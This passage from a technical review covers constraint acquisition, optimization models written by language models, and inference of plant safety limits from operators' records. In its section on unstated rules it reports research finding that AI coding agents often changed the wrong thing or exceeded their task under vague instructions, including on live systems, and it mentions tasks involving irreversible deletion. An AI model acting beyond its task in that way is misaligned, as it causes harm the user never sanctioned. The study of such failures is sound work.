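
1. It makes up an example that satisfies everything it has learned so far but breaks at least one candidate on the list.
2. If the user accepts the example, QuAcq deletes every candidate that the example breaks.
3. If the user rejects it, QuAcq asks about parts of the example to find out which variables are responsible.
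4. It asks a few more questions to find the exact relation between those variables, and adds it to the learned constraints.

It stops when it can't make an example that would tell it anything new.

The third step finds which variables the broken rule involves. In the paper's example, the user rejects the five numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. One of the hidden rules is that the second and third numbers must not add up to the fourth. QuAcq first shows the user only the first three numbers, and the user accepts them. When it adds the fourth, the user objects, so the rule must involve the fourth. The user accepts the first, second and fourth together, so the third is needed too. The user also accepts the third and fourth on their own, and the only remaining candidate rules that could explain the rejection involve the second, so QuAcq has identified all three variables with four questions.

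With 47 variables, finding a pair this way takes about two dozen questions at most. *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (2021) notes that an earlier algorithm, MultiAcq, needs a number of questions proportional to the size of the example, whereas QuAcq's number grows only with its logarithm. Over a whole problem, QuAcq needs on the order of m log n + b questions, where m is the number of true constraints, n the number of variables and b the number of candidates. One "yes" can delete many candidates at once, so the real number is usually much smaller than b. Bessiere and colleagues measured it on several puzzles and test problems:

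| Problem | Variables | True constraints | Candidates | Questions to find an equivalent set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purdey (logic puzzle) | 12 | 27 | 396 | 175 |
| Zebra (logic puzzle) | 25 | 64 | 2,700 | 556 |
| Random constraints | 50 | 122 | 7,350 | 1,082 |
| Sudoku | 81 | 810 | 19,440 | 6,850 |

At 30 seconds a question, answering the questions for Sudoku would take a person 57 hours. The number of questions falls if the user can say more than yes or no. An operator who answers "no, that's too much heat for that feed" has named the variables, so QuAcq can skip the search for them. *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* (Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier system that needs far fewer questions because it uses a small language model to interpret such explanations.

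Balafas and colleagues' method needs fewer questions because it starts with five correct solutions, guesses constraints from the patterns in them and then asks about the guesses. It learned Sudoku with roughly 800 questions, compared with 6,672 for an algorithm that started from nothing. On five problems, including nurse rosters and exam timetables, it needed between about 170 and 860 answers, and its final models matched the correct ones in every sampled test. When the researchers skipped the questions about the guesses, the models rejected between 18% and 67% of valid solutions in the main comparison, and even more on four of the five problems in a second set of results. With so few examples, some of the guessed constraints were only coincidences. In a plant, this error would make the limits too tight, which would at least be noticeable.

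#### What the questions assume

In these experiments, a program that had the correct constraints answered the questions. *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition (2023)* explicitly states the usual assumption that the user answers every question correctly. Simonis's tool does not handle mislabeled examples either, and he remarks that research on noisy data has yet to define a realistic use.

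One wrong answer can make the limit far too high without contradicting any other answer. Suppose the furnace operator mistakenly says "yes" to the second question, 372.5 °C, and answers everything else correctly. The next four answers are all "no", and the software settles on a limit between 372.5 and 373.0 °C, more than five degrees too high. *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (2026) studies the same problem in software that decides which database records refer to the same thing. In its simplest example, one wrong answer produces two wrong decisions and saves a question, and the result is still logically consistent. For a single threshold, the software can check for a mistake by asking again at a temperature slightly below its final answer. A "no" there would expose the mistake.

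A harder problem is that the list of candidates must include the true constraints. Bessiere and colleagues found that when it didn't, an earlier version of QuAcq either learned the wrong constraints or broke down. The new version assumes that it does. For the crude column, an engineer has to include limits on a weighted sum of feed and temperature before the software can ask about one, and has to make the source tank a variable before any question can mention it. So the managers' difficulty in listing limits is partly replaced by the engineer's difficulty in listing the forms a limit could take. The engineer's task is easier, but each added form makes the list of candidates longer.

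Operators' rules are also often conditional. "If the crude comes from that tank, keep the heat down" means that either the crude comes from another tank or the heat is low. *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* notes that the algorithms of its time didn't handle such either-or constraints. An engineer could add this rule to the list as a single candidate, but would have to think of it first.

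Questions about part of an example may also make less sense in a plant than in a puzzle. A Sudoku player can tell whether three squares break a rule without seeing the rest, but an operator asked whether a certain feed and temperature are safe together may reasonably reply that it depends on the pressure.

Replacing the operator with software doesn't avoid this problem. *Learning Symbolic Constraint Representations from Examples (2026)* trains a neural network to answer the questions, so the learning algorithm can use far more of them. A network trained only on complete examples could not reliably classify partial ones. A plant's records contain only complete examples, since every variable has a value at every moment, so a network trained on them would probably have the same weakness.

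The riskiest assumption is that "yes" means an example is safe. When a user accepts an example, QuAcq permanently deletes every candidate constraint that the example breaks, but an operator may only mean that nothing bad comes to mind. The operators at Texas City would probably have said "yes" to a level above the instrument's range, and QuAcq would have deleted the upper limit they needed. Simonis cites research on users who cannot answer some questions. Plant operators should be able to answer "I don't know", which should keep the candidates on the list until an engineer has looked at them. The software could also ask whether the operator has ever run the column under those conditions, which is easy to check against the plant's records.

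## Language models that write the optimization model

An engineer can now describe a planning problem in ordinary words and have a language model turn it into an optimization model. The language model writes out the variables, the objective and the constraints, then writes the code that passes them to a solver. The solver returns the best plan it can find within those constraints.

*OptArgus* describes the chain of people that language models replace, in which someone in the business explains the task, specialists in the field interpret it, operations researchers write the mathematics and programmers write the code. The chain is slow and expensive, which is the reason for automating it. But the specialists are the people most likely to ask about a rule that nobody mentioned. Without them, a rule missing from the description gets into the optimization model only if the language model adds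 it unasked. If it doesn't, the solver will break the rule whenever doing so improves the objective.

### A schedule with no time to rinse

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant makes an acid descaler and a bleach cleaner in the same mixing tank. The planner explains that the tank is free for 10 hours and that a batch of either product takes 2 hours. Descaler earns $500 a batch, bleach cleaner earns $400, and the plant can sell up to three batches of each. If a and b are the numbers of batches, the language model writes:

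maximize 500a + 400b subject to 2a + 2b ≤ 10, a ≤ 3, b ≤ 3, with a and b whole numbers of at least 0.

The solver returns three batches of descaler and two of bleach cleaner, for $2,300. The code runs without errors, the constraints match the planner's description, and the plan is optimal for the problem as described.

But bleach gives off chlorine, a poisonous gas, when it mixes with acid, so operators spend two hours rinsing the tank whenever they switch products. The planner didn't mention the rinse because everyone at the plant knows about it. The schedule fills all 10 hours with production, so the operators must either miss the target or skip the rinse.

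Adding the rule takes more than tightening a number. Let p be 1 if the plant makes any descaler, q be 1 if it makes any bleach cleaner, and r be 1 if operators rinse the tank, with each being 0 otherwise. If the tank starts clean and operators finish one product before starting the other, the constraints become:

2a + 2b + 2r ≤ 10, a ≤ 3p, b ≤ 3q, r ≥ p + q − 1.

The best plan is now three batches of descaler and one of bleach cleaner, for $1,900. A reviewer who compared the original optimization model with the planner's description line by line would have found nothing wrong.

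### Checking the mathematics against the description

*OptArgus* checks optimization models written by language models for errors. It sorts these errors into 83 types, of which 31 concern constraints. One group, "missing implicit constraints", covers rules that people in a field take for granted. In one example, a schedule assigns a crew to every flight but leaves some crews stranded away from their base. In another, a warehouse plan loads an order without using a loading bay. In a third, a plan sends automated vehicles between points that no track connects. The missing rinse would belong with the stranded crews because both involve a default rule of the business.

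The system consists of several agents, each a language model with its own instructions. A coordinator reads the description, separates firm requirements from preferences, and usually calls one or two of four specialists. The constraint specialist compares the rules in the text with the mathematics, looking for optimization models that can still be solved but don't mean what the text says. A fixed procedure then ranks the findings and discards weak or duplicate ones. If none remain, the system reports no error.

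The instructions tell the coordinator not to invent missing business rules, and to record an assumption where the description is incomplete. They tell the constraint specialist that an argument resting on words like "might imply" is usually a reason to stay silent. This restraint makes sense for a system that has to avoid false alarms, but it would probably also keep the system from mentioning the rinse.

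The restraint reduces false alarms. On 484 optimization models that experts had certified as correct, *OptArgus* reported no error 85% of the time, compared with 48% for a single language model given the same list of error types. On 1,266 optimization models with one planted error each, *OptArgus* identified the exact type of error in its first finding 40% of the time, compared with 34% for the single language model.

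The researchers also had 13 language models write 6,292 optimization models, and experts found constraint errors in 571 of them, or about 9%. *OptArgus* scored 0.58 at detecting these errors, against 0.50 for the single language model, on a scale where 1 means no missed errors and no false alarms. The experts labeled only broad families of error, so the score doesn't show how many missing implicit constraints the system caught.

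Some optimization models gave the right optimal value but still contained an error. This can happen when a missing constraint isn't active in the test problem. ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B, a small language model trained to write optimization models, produced 354 with the right optimal value, and 31% of those contained an error. Among the models with the right optimal value from the more capable Kimi-K2.5, 4% contained an error. The researchers left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro because the problems were too easy for them, so the error rates are weak evidence of how the best current language models would perform.

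The larger difficulty for a plant is that the experts certified an optimization model as correct only if they could trace it to the text. If the text leaves out the rinse, the certified model will leave it out too. A language model that added two hours of rinsing unasked might even lose marks, because one of the 83 error types is a constraint stricter than the problem intended.

### Checking against textbook problems and common sense

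Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Opt-Verifier*, bring in knowledge from outside the description. Their system works in five steps:

1. A language model identifies the textbook problem that the description most resembles and lists the constraints that normally come with it.
2. It writes the optimization model with that list in view.
3. One agent translates the finished mathematics back into a list of constraints, and another compares the two lists.
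4. After the solver has run, one agent describes the resulting plan in words and another looks for anything absurd in it.
5. A last agent revises the optimization model using the comments from both checks.

In one test, nine reservoirs are connected by canals, and the task is to send as much water as possible from the first to the last. GPT-4o-mini included the capacity of each canal but omitted the constraint that the water entering an intermediate reservoir must equal the water leaving it. The solver could then fill every canal to capacity, with water appearing in some reservoirs and vanishing from others. GPT-4o-mini included this constraint when the researchers had it write out the standard maximum-flow problem, so it could produce the rule but did not do so from the reservoir description alone.

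Liu and colleagues report a figure of 37.3% for missing constraints on NL4Opt, a set of 289 elementary problems, and 20.0% on the harder Mamo ComplexLP. Their table, titled "The proportion of errors", omits the name of the language model and the total behind the percentages. If the percentages are shares of all errors, missing constraints are a common cause of failure. An engineer can't tell from them how likely a new optimization model is to lack a constraint.

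Both checks were worse at catching constraint errors than errors in the variables or the objective. The comparison with the textbook problem caught 67% of constraint errors, 83% of variable errors and 89% of objective errors. The check on the finished plan caught 79%, 95% and 94%, respectively.

The whole system raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 65% to 97% on NL4Opt and from 28% to 67% on Mamo ComplexLP. Without the check on the finished plan, accuracy on Mamo ComplexLP would have been 53%. GPT-4o-mini is an old language model, and newer ones need less help with problems like these. Accuracy here means reaching the right optimal value, and *OptArgus* found that an optimization model can do that even when a constraint is missing.

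Most of the implicit constraints in the published examples are mathematical. For a fishery choosing between sled dogs and trucks, the system identified that the number of trips can't be negative and should be a whole number. Omitting these constraints would spoil the plan, but they don't protect anyone's safety.

For the mixing tank, whether the optimization model included cleaning time would depend largely on which textbook problem the language model chose. The standard product-mix problem has no cleaning time, but the standard problem of scheduling with changeovers does. The check on the finished plan may be more likely to catch the hazard, because a description of acid descaler and bleach cleaner going through one tank on the same day could well prompt the familiar warning about mixing them.

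### Do language models follow rules that nobody stated?

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests this more directly, though outside optimization. It gave 16 language models 205 tasks on a simulated iPhone. Each request left out something that the user would expect and that the language model could discover by looking around the phone. In one task, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so they can each listen to a podcast through one earbud. To pass, the language model has to switch to mono sound and center the balance, which the settings show is far to the right. Other tasks involve irreversible harm, such as deleting old files that have no backup.

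| Language model | All tasks passed | Irreversible-harm tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.7% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 27.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.5% | 30.4% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 4.9% | 5.4% |

The other eight models were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek R1, two versions of Llama 4 and two of GPT-OSS. Each passed between 9.8% and 30.2% of the tasks.

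Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a task only if at least one leading language model failed it and at least one passed it, so these figures don't mean that language models mishandle half of all ordinary requests. Newer language models have replaced those in the table and may do much better, though progress on this test was uneven. GPT-5 scored higher than both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

The failures are more useful to a plant than the scores. In many of them, the language model acted without looking for information available on the phone. A language model that writes an optimization model from a short description has no other source to check. Giving it the operating procedures and incident reports might therefore help, provided that it reads them and they contain the rule.

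In *SPOC*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) ran the same household tasks with the safety rules stated and with them hidden. A language model controlled a simulated one-armed robot, which had to finish each task without causing a hazard such as a fire, a spill or an injury. Hiding the rules cut o4-mini's success rate from 28% to 1.3% and GPT-5 mini's from 24% to zero. The other eight language models (GPT-5 nano, gpt-oss-20b and six versions of Qwen) never succeeded with the rules hidden.

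The benchmark has only 25 tasks, so o4-mini's 1.3% over three runs is one success in 75 attempts. Some of the hidden rules were also impossible to guess exactly. For example, a robot could infer that it should turn off a tap, but not that the test allowed only three steps to do so. The language models were mostly small, and all have since been superseded. The size of the drop is therefore a poor guide to current systems, though *AM-Bench* also found a large fall in compliance when instructions left out constraints.

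Even with the rules stated, the best language model failed 72% of the time. Optimization has an advantage because the language model has to get a rule right only once. After the language model has correctly written the rinse into the constraints, the solver will allow for it in every schedule.

A language model could also ask the planner, who would have answered a question about cleaning the tank in seconds. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI coding agents hold back when instructions are incomplete. They wrote 69 software-maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of a project, in 32 versions each, from fully explicit to vague. The agents ran on Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. In 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the setup, the agents changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. They were barely more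 cautious when the wording placed the task on a shared or live system, where mistakes would spread.

Ji and colleagues had switched off the step in which a person confirms each action. That step may not be a strong safeguard anyway. They cite a report by Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, but a planner who has approved hundreds of good schedules is unlikely to check the next one for a missing rinse.

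### Could a language model supply limits that a plant forgot?

Language models are trained on text about far more plants than any site team has worked in. If someone asked a current language model how a hot carbon-steel pipe carrying sulfur compounds could fail, the answer would very likely include sulfidation, which the hazard team at Richmond overlooked. A model might also propose a maximum liquid level for a distillation tower, which the limits at Texas City lacked.

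This makes hazard studies a promising use. A language model could propose causes for each deviation, and the team could reject those that don't apply. It could also work through pairs of deviations, such as more feed together with more heat, which would take a team far too long. The low scores on phone and household tasks are weak evidence against this idea, because those language models were given tasks to finish and weren't asked to list hazards. The reservoir test suggests that asking directly can get a language model to state a rule it otherwise leaves out.

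General knowledge helps less when a limit is specific to one plant. Suppose the mixing tank has a stretch of pipe that doesn't drain properly, so the operators rinse twice, which takes four hours. A language model that knows about acid and bleach might add the usual two-hour rinse. The solver would then schedule three batches of descaler and one of bleach cleaner, with only half the rinsing time the tank needs. With the required four-hour rinse, the best plan is three batches of descaler and no bleach cleaner, for $1,500. Including the two-hour rinse may even be worse than including none, because a reviewer who sees a rinse in the schedule has less reason to ask about it.

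The Richmond pipe had a similar problem. A language model could have named sulfidation, but someone would still have had to measure the silicon in each length of pipe. The refinery's own specialists had already given warnings for ten years, so another warning might not have changed anything.

The single language model in the *OptArgus* tests also raised false alarms, reporting errors in about half of the optimization models that were correct. In a hazard study, a bad suggestion takes up a minute or two of the team's time. If the language model writes the same suggestion into the optimizer as a constraint, it can cost the plant money every day. It would be safer to run the language model twice, once to translate the description faithfully and once to list possible missing limits. People who know the equipment could then decide which limits to add and what values to set.

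None of these benchmarks tests a language model in a hazard study. A fair test couldn't use Richmond or Texas City, because language models were probably trained on the accident reports. It would need unpublished studies from working plants. Engineers at each site would count the real limits that the language model found and the original team had missed, and the useless suggestions they had to read to find those limits.

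## Inferring constraints from operators' past decisions

A plant's records contain evidence of its operators' unwritten limits. If operators could have earned more hundreds of times by raising the furnace temperature and never did, something probably stopped them. Constraint inference estimates such limits from demonstrations, which are records of what operators or planners did. It can work even if nobody has put the limit into words and no instrument measures the damage it prevents, as long as the operators avoided that damage.

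The method depends on knowing what the operators wanted. A low temperature suggests a hidden limit only if a higher one would have been more profitable. Most of the algorithms below therefore start from a known profit function and search for the missing limit that would explain the operators' choices.

### Inverting the worked example

In the worked example, profit is 100x + 40y, where x is the increase in feed and y the increase in furnace temperature, and the written limits are x ≤ 20, y ≤ 30 and x + y ≤ 40. Suppose an engineer has the records but doesn't know the operators' rule. In the records, the column always runs at (20, 15), which earns 2,600, although the written limits allow (20, 20), which would earn 2,800.

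A rule of y ≤ 15 would explain this, and so would the true rule, x + 2y ≤ 50. So would any limit of the form ax + by ≤ 20a + 15b, if b is positive and a is at most 2.5 times b. When a is exactly 2.5 times b, the limit becomes 100x + 40y ≤ 2,600, which only means that the operators never earn more than 2,600. More records at the same prices wouldn't help distinguish these limits, because the operators would make the same choice every time.

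Now profit changes to 40x + 100y, and the operators move to (0, 25). This rules out y ≤ 15. It also rules out the cap of 2,600, which would have let them move to (10, 30) and earn 3,400 at the new prices. If the missing limit is a single straight line, it has to pass through both points the operators chose, and only x + 2y ≤ 50 does.

Two limits acting together, such as 9x + 20y ≤ 500 and x + y ≤ 35, could still produce the same choices. This pair allows (15, 18), which breaks the true rule. A third set of prices would distinguish the pair from the true rule. If profit were 60x + 100y, operators following the true rule would return to (20, 15), while those following the pair would choose about (18.2, 16.8).

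The engineer therefore needs records from times when the operators had different objectives. Determining a straight-line limit on two variables takes two different points, and one that involved all 47 variables of the refinery controller described earlier would take 47. A limit that was never active at the recorded prices, like the earlier variant y ≤ 25 at the first prices, has no effect on the recorded decisions, so the engineer cannot infer it from them.

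### Fitting a limit to the optimality conditions

Inverse optimization automates this reasoning. As Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021) explain in *Inverse Optimization*, a survey of the field, it starts with decisions and produces an objective or constraints that make them optimal. To find a missing limit, an engineer would:

1. Choose a form for it, such as ax + by ≤ c, with a, b and c unknown.
2. Write down the KKT conditions for each recorded decision, including an unknown multiplier on the missing limit.
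3. Have software search for values of a, b, c and the multipliers that satisfy the conditions for every decision at once.

Real operators are never exactly optimal, so the software usually minimizes the mismatch in the third step instead of insisting on a perfect fit.

A good fit is weak evidence that the limit is real. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi (2022) point out in *Learning Acceptability Criteria from Good and Bad Decisions* that a suitably tailored constraint can make any decision optimal. The cap of 2,600 did this for (20, 15). Chan and colleagues describe a method that uses such a cap deliberately, because it makes the remaining calculation much easier. On a plant, such a cap would forbid every improvement, including safe ones.

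If the engineer chooses the right form for a limit, very little data may be enough to learn it. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) tested this on four simulated robots in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. The software was given the form of each limit with one number missing, and from a single recorded run it had to learn both that number and how the robot moved.

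| Simulated robot | True value | Inferred value |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter avoiding an obstacle | 64 | 64 |
| Swimmer avoiding an obstacle | 0.04 | 0.048 |
| Two-legged runner with a position limit | −3 | −2.98 |
| Four-legged walker with a position limit | −3 | −2.05 |

The last robot's recorded run fit the optimality conditions less well, which Zhang and colleagues think explains the larger error. Engineers can measure that mismatch without knowing the true limit, so it could serve as a warning on a plant. The estimated limits for the runner and the walker were too strict. ICSDICE, an earlier method given the same form and more data, put the walker's limit at −3.99, which would let the walker go almost a full unit too far.

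### Ruling out what operators never did

Scobee and Sastry developed a method that doesn't assume perfect operators. It assumes only that they are more likely to choose a more rewarding course of action. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, build on this idea. If ξ is one run of the plant, R(ξ) is its total reward and C is the set of forbidden states, the probability of a run that avoids C is

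P(ξ | C) = e^R(ξ) / Z(C),

where Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all the runs that avoid C. A run that enters C has a probability of zero. Forbidding something the operators never did makes Z(C) smaller, so the runs they did choose become more probable. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It starts with no forbidden states and lists every state that the demonstrations never visit.
2. For each state on the list, it calculates how much more probable the demonstrations would be if that state were forbidden.
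3. It forbids the state with the largest gain. This removes the most behavior that the model predicted but the operators never showed.
4. It repeats the calculation until the largest gain falls below a threshold.

Suppose the column has only three settings, with profit measured in hundreds, and the operators always choose (20, 15). The other two are (20, 20), which is more profitable but unsafe, and (20, 10), which is safe but earns only 2,400.

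| Forbidden settings | Predicted chance of (20, 15) | Gain in log-probability from the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | |
| (20, 20) | 88% | 2.02 |
| (20, 20) and (20, 10) | 100% | 0.13 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the algorithm stops after forbidding the unsafe setting. With a threshold of 0.05, it also forbids (20, 10), which the operators avoided only because it earned less. Both thresholds are within the usual range of 0.01 to 2 that Shah and colleagues give, and they call choosing the threshold arguably the most critical step.

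Shah and colleagues extend the method to experts with different preferences. Their algorithm groups the demonstrations, estimates each group's preferences, and adds a forbidden state only if doing so makes the full set of demonstrations more probable. In a plant, one shift might prioritize saving fuel and another throughput. These differences would provide some of the variety that constraint inference needs, even if prices stayed the same.

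They tested it on a small grid where two simulated experts, one preferring grass and the other rocks, had to avoid water. The mean squared error of the inferred constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for an earlier maximum-likelihood method and 0.36 for one using a neural network. Separating the two kinds of expert accounted for little of this improvement. In 50 repetitions, a version that assumed all experts had the same preferences had an average error of 0.027, against 0.023 for the full version. The rest of the improvement may have come from estimating preferences at all.

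On average, about 13% of the squares that the full version marked as forbidden were safe ones that neither expert had visited. The method could also miss a real limit because of one operator slip or faulty sensor reading, since a state that appears even once in the demonstrations can never be marked as forbidden.

### A game between a controller and a constraint

In 2023, Konwoo Kim and colleagues introduced another approach, which treats inference as a two-player game. One player trains controllers to earn as much reward as possible. The other looks for a constraint that separates those controllers from the experts. Cho, Jang and Park (2025) adapt the game in *ILCL* and write the two objectives as follows.

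The constraint player chooses C_k to

maximize Σ_{i≤k} E_{π_i}[C(ξ)] subject to E_{π_E}[C(ξ)] = 0.

The controller player then chooses π_{k+1} to

maximize E_π[R(ξ)] subject to E_π[C_k(ξ)] = 0.

C(ξ) is 1 if run ξ breaks the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. The policies π₁ to π_k are the controllers trained so far, and π_E is the experts' policy. The method finds the constraint that rules out as many of the controllers' runs as possible without ruling out any of the experts' runs, then trains the next controller to get as much reward as possible without breaking that constraint.

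On the crude column, the game might go like this, with the two sets of prices as two tasks:

1. With only the written limits, the controller goes to (20, 20) at the first prices and (10, 30) at the second.
2. The constraint player proposes x + y ≤ 35. This rejects both settings and accepts the operators' choices of (20, 15) and (0, 25).
3. The new controller matches the operators at the first prices but goes to (5, 30) at the second, where it earns 3,200 to their 2,500.
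4. The constraint player now needs a limit that rejects (5, 30) as well, and proposes x + 2y ≤ 50.
5. The next controller makes the same choices as the operators in both tasks, so the game ends.

With records from the first prices alone, the game would have produced the limit x + y ≤ 35. An engineer who entered that limit would have had no trouble until prices changed and the optimizer violated the operators' real rule by 15. This is a good reason to combine demonstrations from several tasks, as Kim's team did.

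Some methods train a safe controller without stating the constraint. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, estimate how closely each state resembles the demonstrations and make actions in unfamiliar states less attractive. They argue that rejecting a whole run because of one unfamiliar step makes a controller too cautious, whereas judging each step lets it learn to return to safety. The drawback for a plant is that engineers get no explicit limit to check with a metallurgist or enter in another optimizer.

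### Learning from rejected decisions

Knowing which decisions an expert has rejected can help rule out constraints that are consistent with all the accepted ones. If an operator had refused to run the column at (15, 18), the engineer could have ruled out the pair of limits in the worked example without waiting for a third set of prices.

Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi use both kinds of decision to infer a convex safe region. Their method has four steps:

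1. Find the smallest convex region that contains all the accepted decisions, and the point in it with the best objective value.
2. Add a limit that prevents the objective from improving beyond that point.
3. Search for further limits such that every accepted decision meets all of them and every rejected decision breaks at least one.
4. If several sets of limits qualify, choose the one that keeps the limits far from the rejected decisions and close to the accepted ones.

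The second step is another version of the profit cap. It simplifies the calculation, but a plant would probably want to leave it out, since the point of installing an optimizer is to do better than the best setting so far. The third step needs at most one limit for each rejected decision. It fails if a rejected decision lies inside the region from the first step, which could easily happen if two shifts disagree about what is safe.

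A test of the method used radiotherapy plans for breast cancer, each of which an oncologist accepts or rejects. The written guidelines predict these decisions poorly, since none of the accepted plans in the data met all eight. The method inferred ten limits from 60% of the plans and was then tested on the rest. On average, 98.4% of the test plans that met the inferred limits were labeled as accepted, and 94.2% of the accepted plans met the limits.

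These figures are much less impressive than they look, because only five of the 105 plans came from real patients, four accepted and one rejected. The researchers made the other 100 by randomly changing the doses by 20% and giving each copy the same label as its original. Copies of the same patient's plan therefore ended up in both the training data and the test data, and every rejected plan came from one patient. No oncologist checked whether the altered plans were still acceptable. The test shows that the method can recognize variations on five plans, but not how well it would work for a new patient.

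### Learning without unsafe examples

A plant can't deliberately run unsafely to collect examples of what to avoid. ICSDICE learns from a second set of data that may contain violations, as well as from the experts' runs. Zhang and colleagues, in a paper from October 2026, replace this second set with counterfactual trajectories, which are simulated runs showing what would have happened if the expert had acted differently. The procedure is:

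1. Fit a model of how the system moves, using only the experts' safe runs.
2. Take a stretch of 24 steps from a run and change the expert's actions at random, in 64 different ways.
3. Use the model to predict where each altered sequence would lead and how much reward it would earn, including an estimate of the reward after the 24 steps.
4. Keep the sequences that would have earned more than the expert's own actions.
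5. Train a neural network to classify the kept sequences as unsafe and the expert's runs as safe, while also fitting an approximate version of the KKT conditions.

The fourth step rests on a short proof. Suppose the expert's run is the best possible one that obeys the limits, and an altered sequence from the same starting point would earn more reward. If the altered sequence obeyed the limits, the expert's run would not be the best, so the altered sequence must break a limit somewhere. The proof also assumes an exact model and an exact estimate of later reward. The method was tested with learned versions of both on five simulated robots, and on each robot at least 92% of the sequences it kept contained a real violation.

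The first neural-network tests used four two-dimensional mazes with hidden obstacles. Zhang and colleagues scored each method by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true unsafe regions by the total area the two covered, so a perfect match scores 1. The new method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE and 0.38 for SMODICE, an imitation method adapted to the task. A planner that used the new method's inferred obstacles to find a route spent 4% to 9% of its time inside the real ones, about half as much as with ICSDICE or less. A planner that knew the true obstacles still spent up to 6% of its time inside them, because it sometimes cut across corners.

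The five walking and running robots were harder. The figures below are the average number of violations in 1,000 steps.

| Simulated robot and limit | New method | ICSDICE | SMODICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, speed | 2.8 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| Four-legged, joint speeds | 15.3 | 82.3 | 124.2 |
| One-legged, foot angle | 17.6 | 110.6 | 82.9 |
| Two-legged runner, position | 54.3 | 83.0 | 313.1 |
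| Two-legged walker, speed | 74.3 | 170.1 | 37.6 |

This is a clear improvement over ICSDICE, but the walker still broke its limit in 7% of steps. SMODICE broke the limit less often but earned much less reward. The claim to need no unsafe data applies only to inferring the limit. To train the controllers that produced these figures, Zhang and colleagues gave every method another 200,000 recorded steps, which could include violations, and used the inferred limit to filter them.

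Zhang and colleagues also tested the two sources of evidence separately. With only the counterfactual trajectories, the network ranked states by risk fairly well but classified every state in the test data as unsafe. With only the optimality conditions, it was too permissive on four of the five robots. Using both came closest to the true proportion of safe states, although on the one-legged robot the network classified only 24% of states as safe when 45% were.

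The method also needs an accurate reward function. When the researchers replaced the true reward with a learned one, violations by the four-legged robot with the joint limit rose from 15 to 89. Training the learned reward to match the slopes of the true one reduced them to 67, but that requires knowing the true reward. A refinery knows its prices, so it may be able to specify the reward more accurately than most users, provided that its operators were pursuing profit.

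The assumption that the expert did as well as possible is more worrying. A counterfactual method trained on the operators' records at ENEOS Materials would probably have found the learned controller's steam-saving moves, which used both valves at once, and classified them as unsafe. Such a method can't tell a move that operators avoided from one they couldn't make or hadn't thought of.

### Choosing which demonstrations to collect

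Operators' records may contain thousands of nearly identical days. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, have the software choose what the expert should demonstrate next. In their experiments, the expert takes the shortest smooth path around a hidden obstacle. The path reveals the obstacle's edge only where it presses against it, so the software looks for a start and a goal that will force the path against an uncertain part of the edge:

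1. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both an estimate and its uncertainty at every point, to the places where earlier paths touched the obstacle.
2. It draws several possible edges that are consistent with the data.
3. On each possible edge, it finds the point where the model is least certain.
4. It picks a start and a goal such that the shortest safe path between them would probably touch the obstacle near that point.
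5. It adds the new demonstrations to the data and begins again.

With a simulated wheeled robot and three obstacle shapes, the method correctly classified 99.6% to 100% of 2,500 test points as safe or unsafe, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% for random starts and goals. With a simulated quadcopter, accuracy was 99.2% for the method and 94.2% for random starts and goals. The difference matters more than it may seem, because the errors with random choices were mostly near the obstacle's edge, and an optimizer tends to operate at the edge of the safe region. Qiu and colleagues report that their method was also more accurate on a real robot arm with seven joints, but they give no figure.

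For the crude column, the software could choose prices instead of starts and goals. To tell the rule x + 2y ≤ 50 from the pair of limits that mimicked it, the engineer would ask operators to run a training simulator as if profit were 60x + 100y. Repeating either earlier set of prices would waste their time. Using the real column would be riskier, because in the robot experiments the software accepted some starts and goals that it rated only 30% or 55% likely to be safe, which is fine in a simulation but not in a refinery.

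### Limits on the order of events

The mixing tank in the earlier example has to be rinsed between acid descaler and bleach cleaner. This rule depends on what the tank held before, so no limit on its present temperature or level can express it. Temporal logic, which gives exact meanings to words such as "always", "eventually" and "until", could express it as "after descaler, no bleach until a rinse".

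Cho and colleagues infer rules of this kind with the two-player game. Their constraint player is a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of candidate formulas, then recombines and alters the best ones. A formula's score is the proportion of the earlier controllers' runs that it rejects, minus a deduction for length. If it rejects even one expert demonstration, its basic score is zero. The controller player is a reinforcement learner with a Lagrangian penalty for breaking the current formula.

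In one simulated task, the hidden rule was to stay at least 0.2 units from red areas at all times, and at least 0.25 from blue areas until coming within 0.08 of a green one. From 20 demonstrations, the method found nearly the same rule, with distances of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081.

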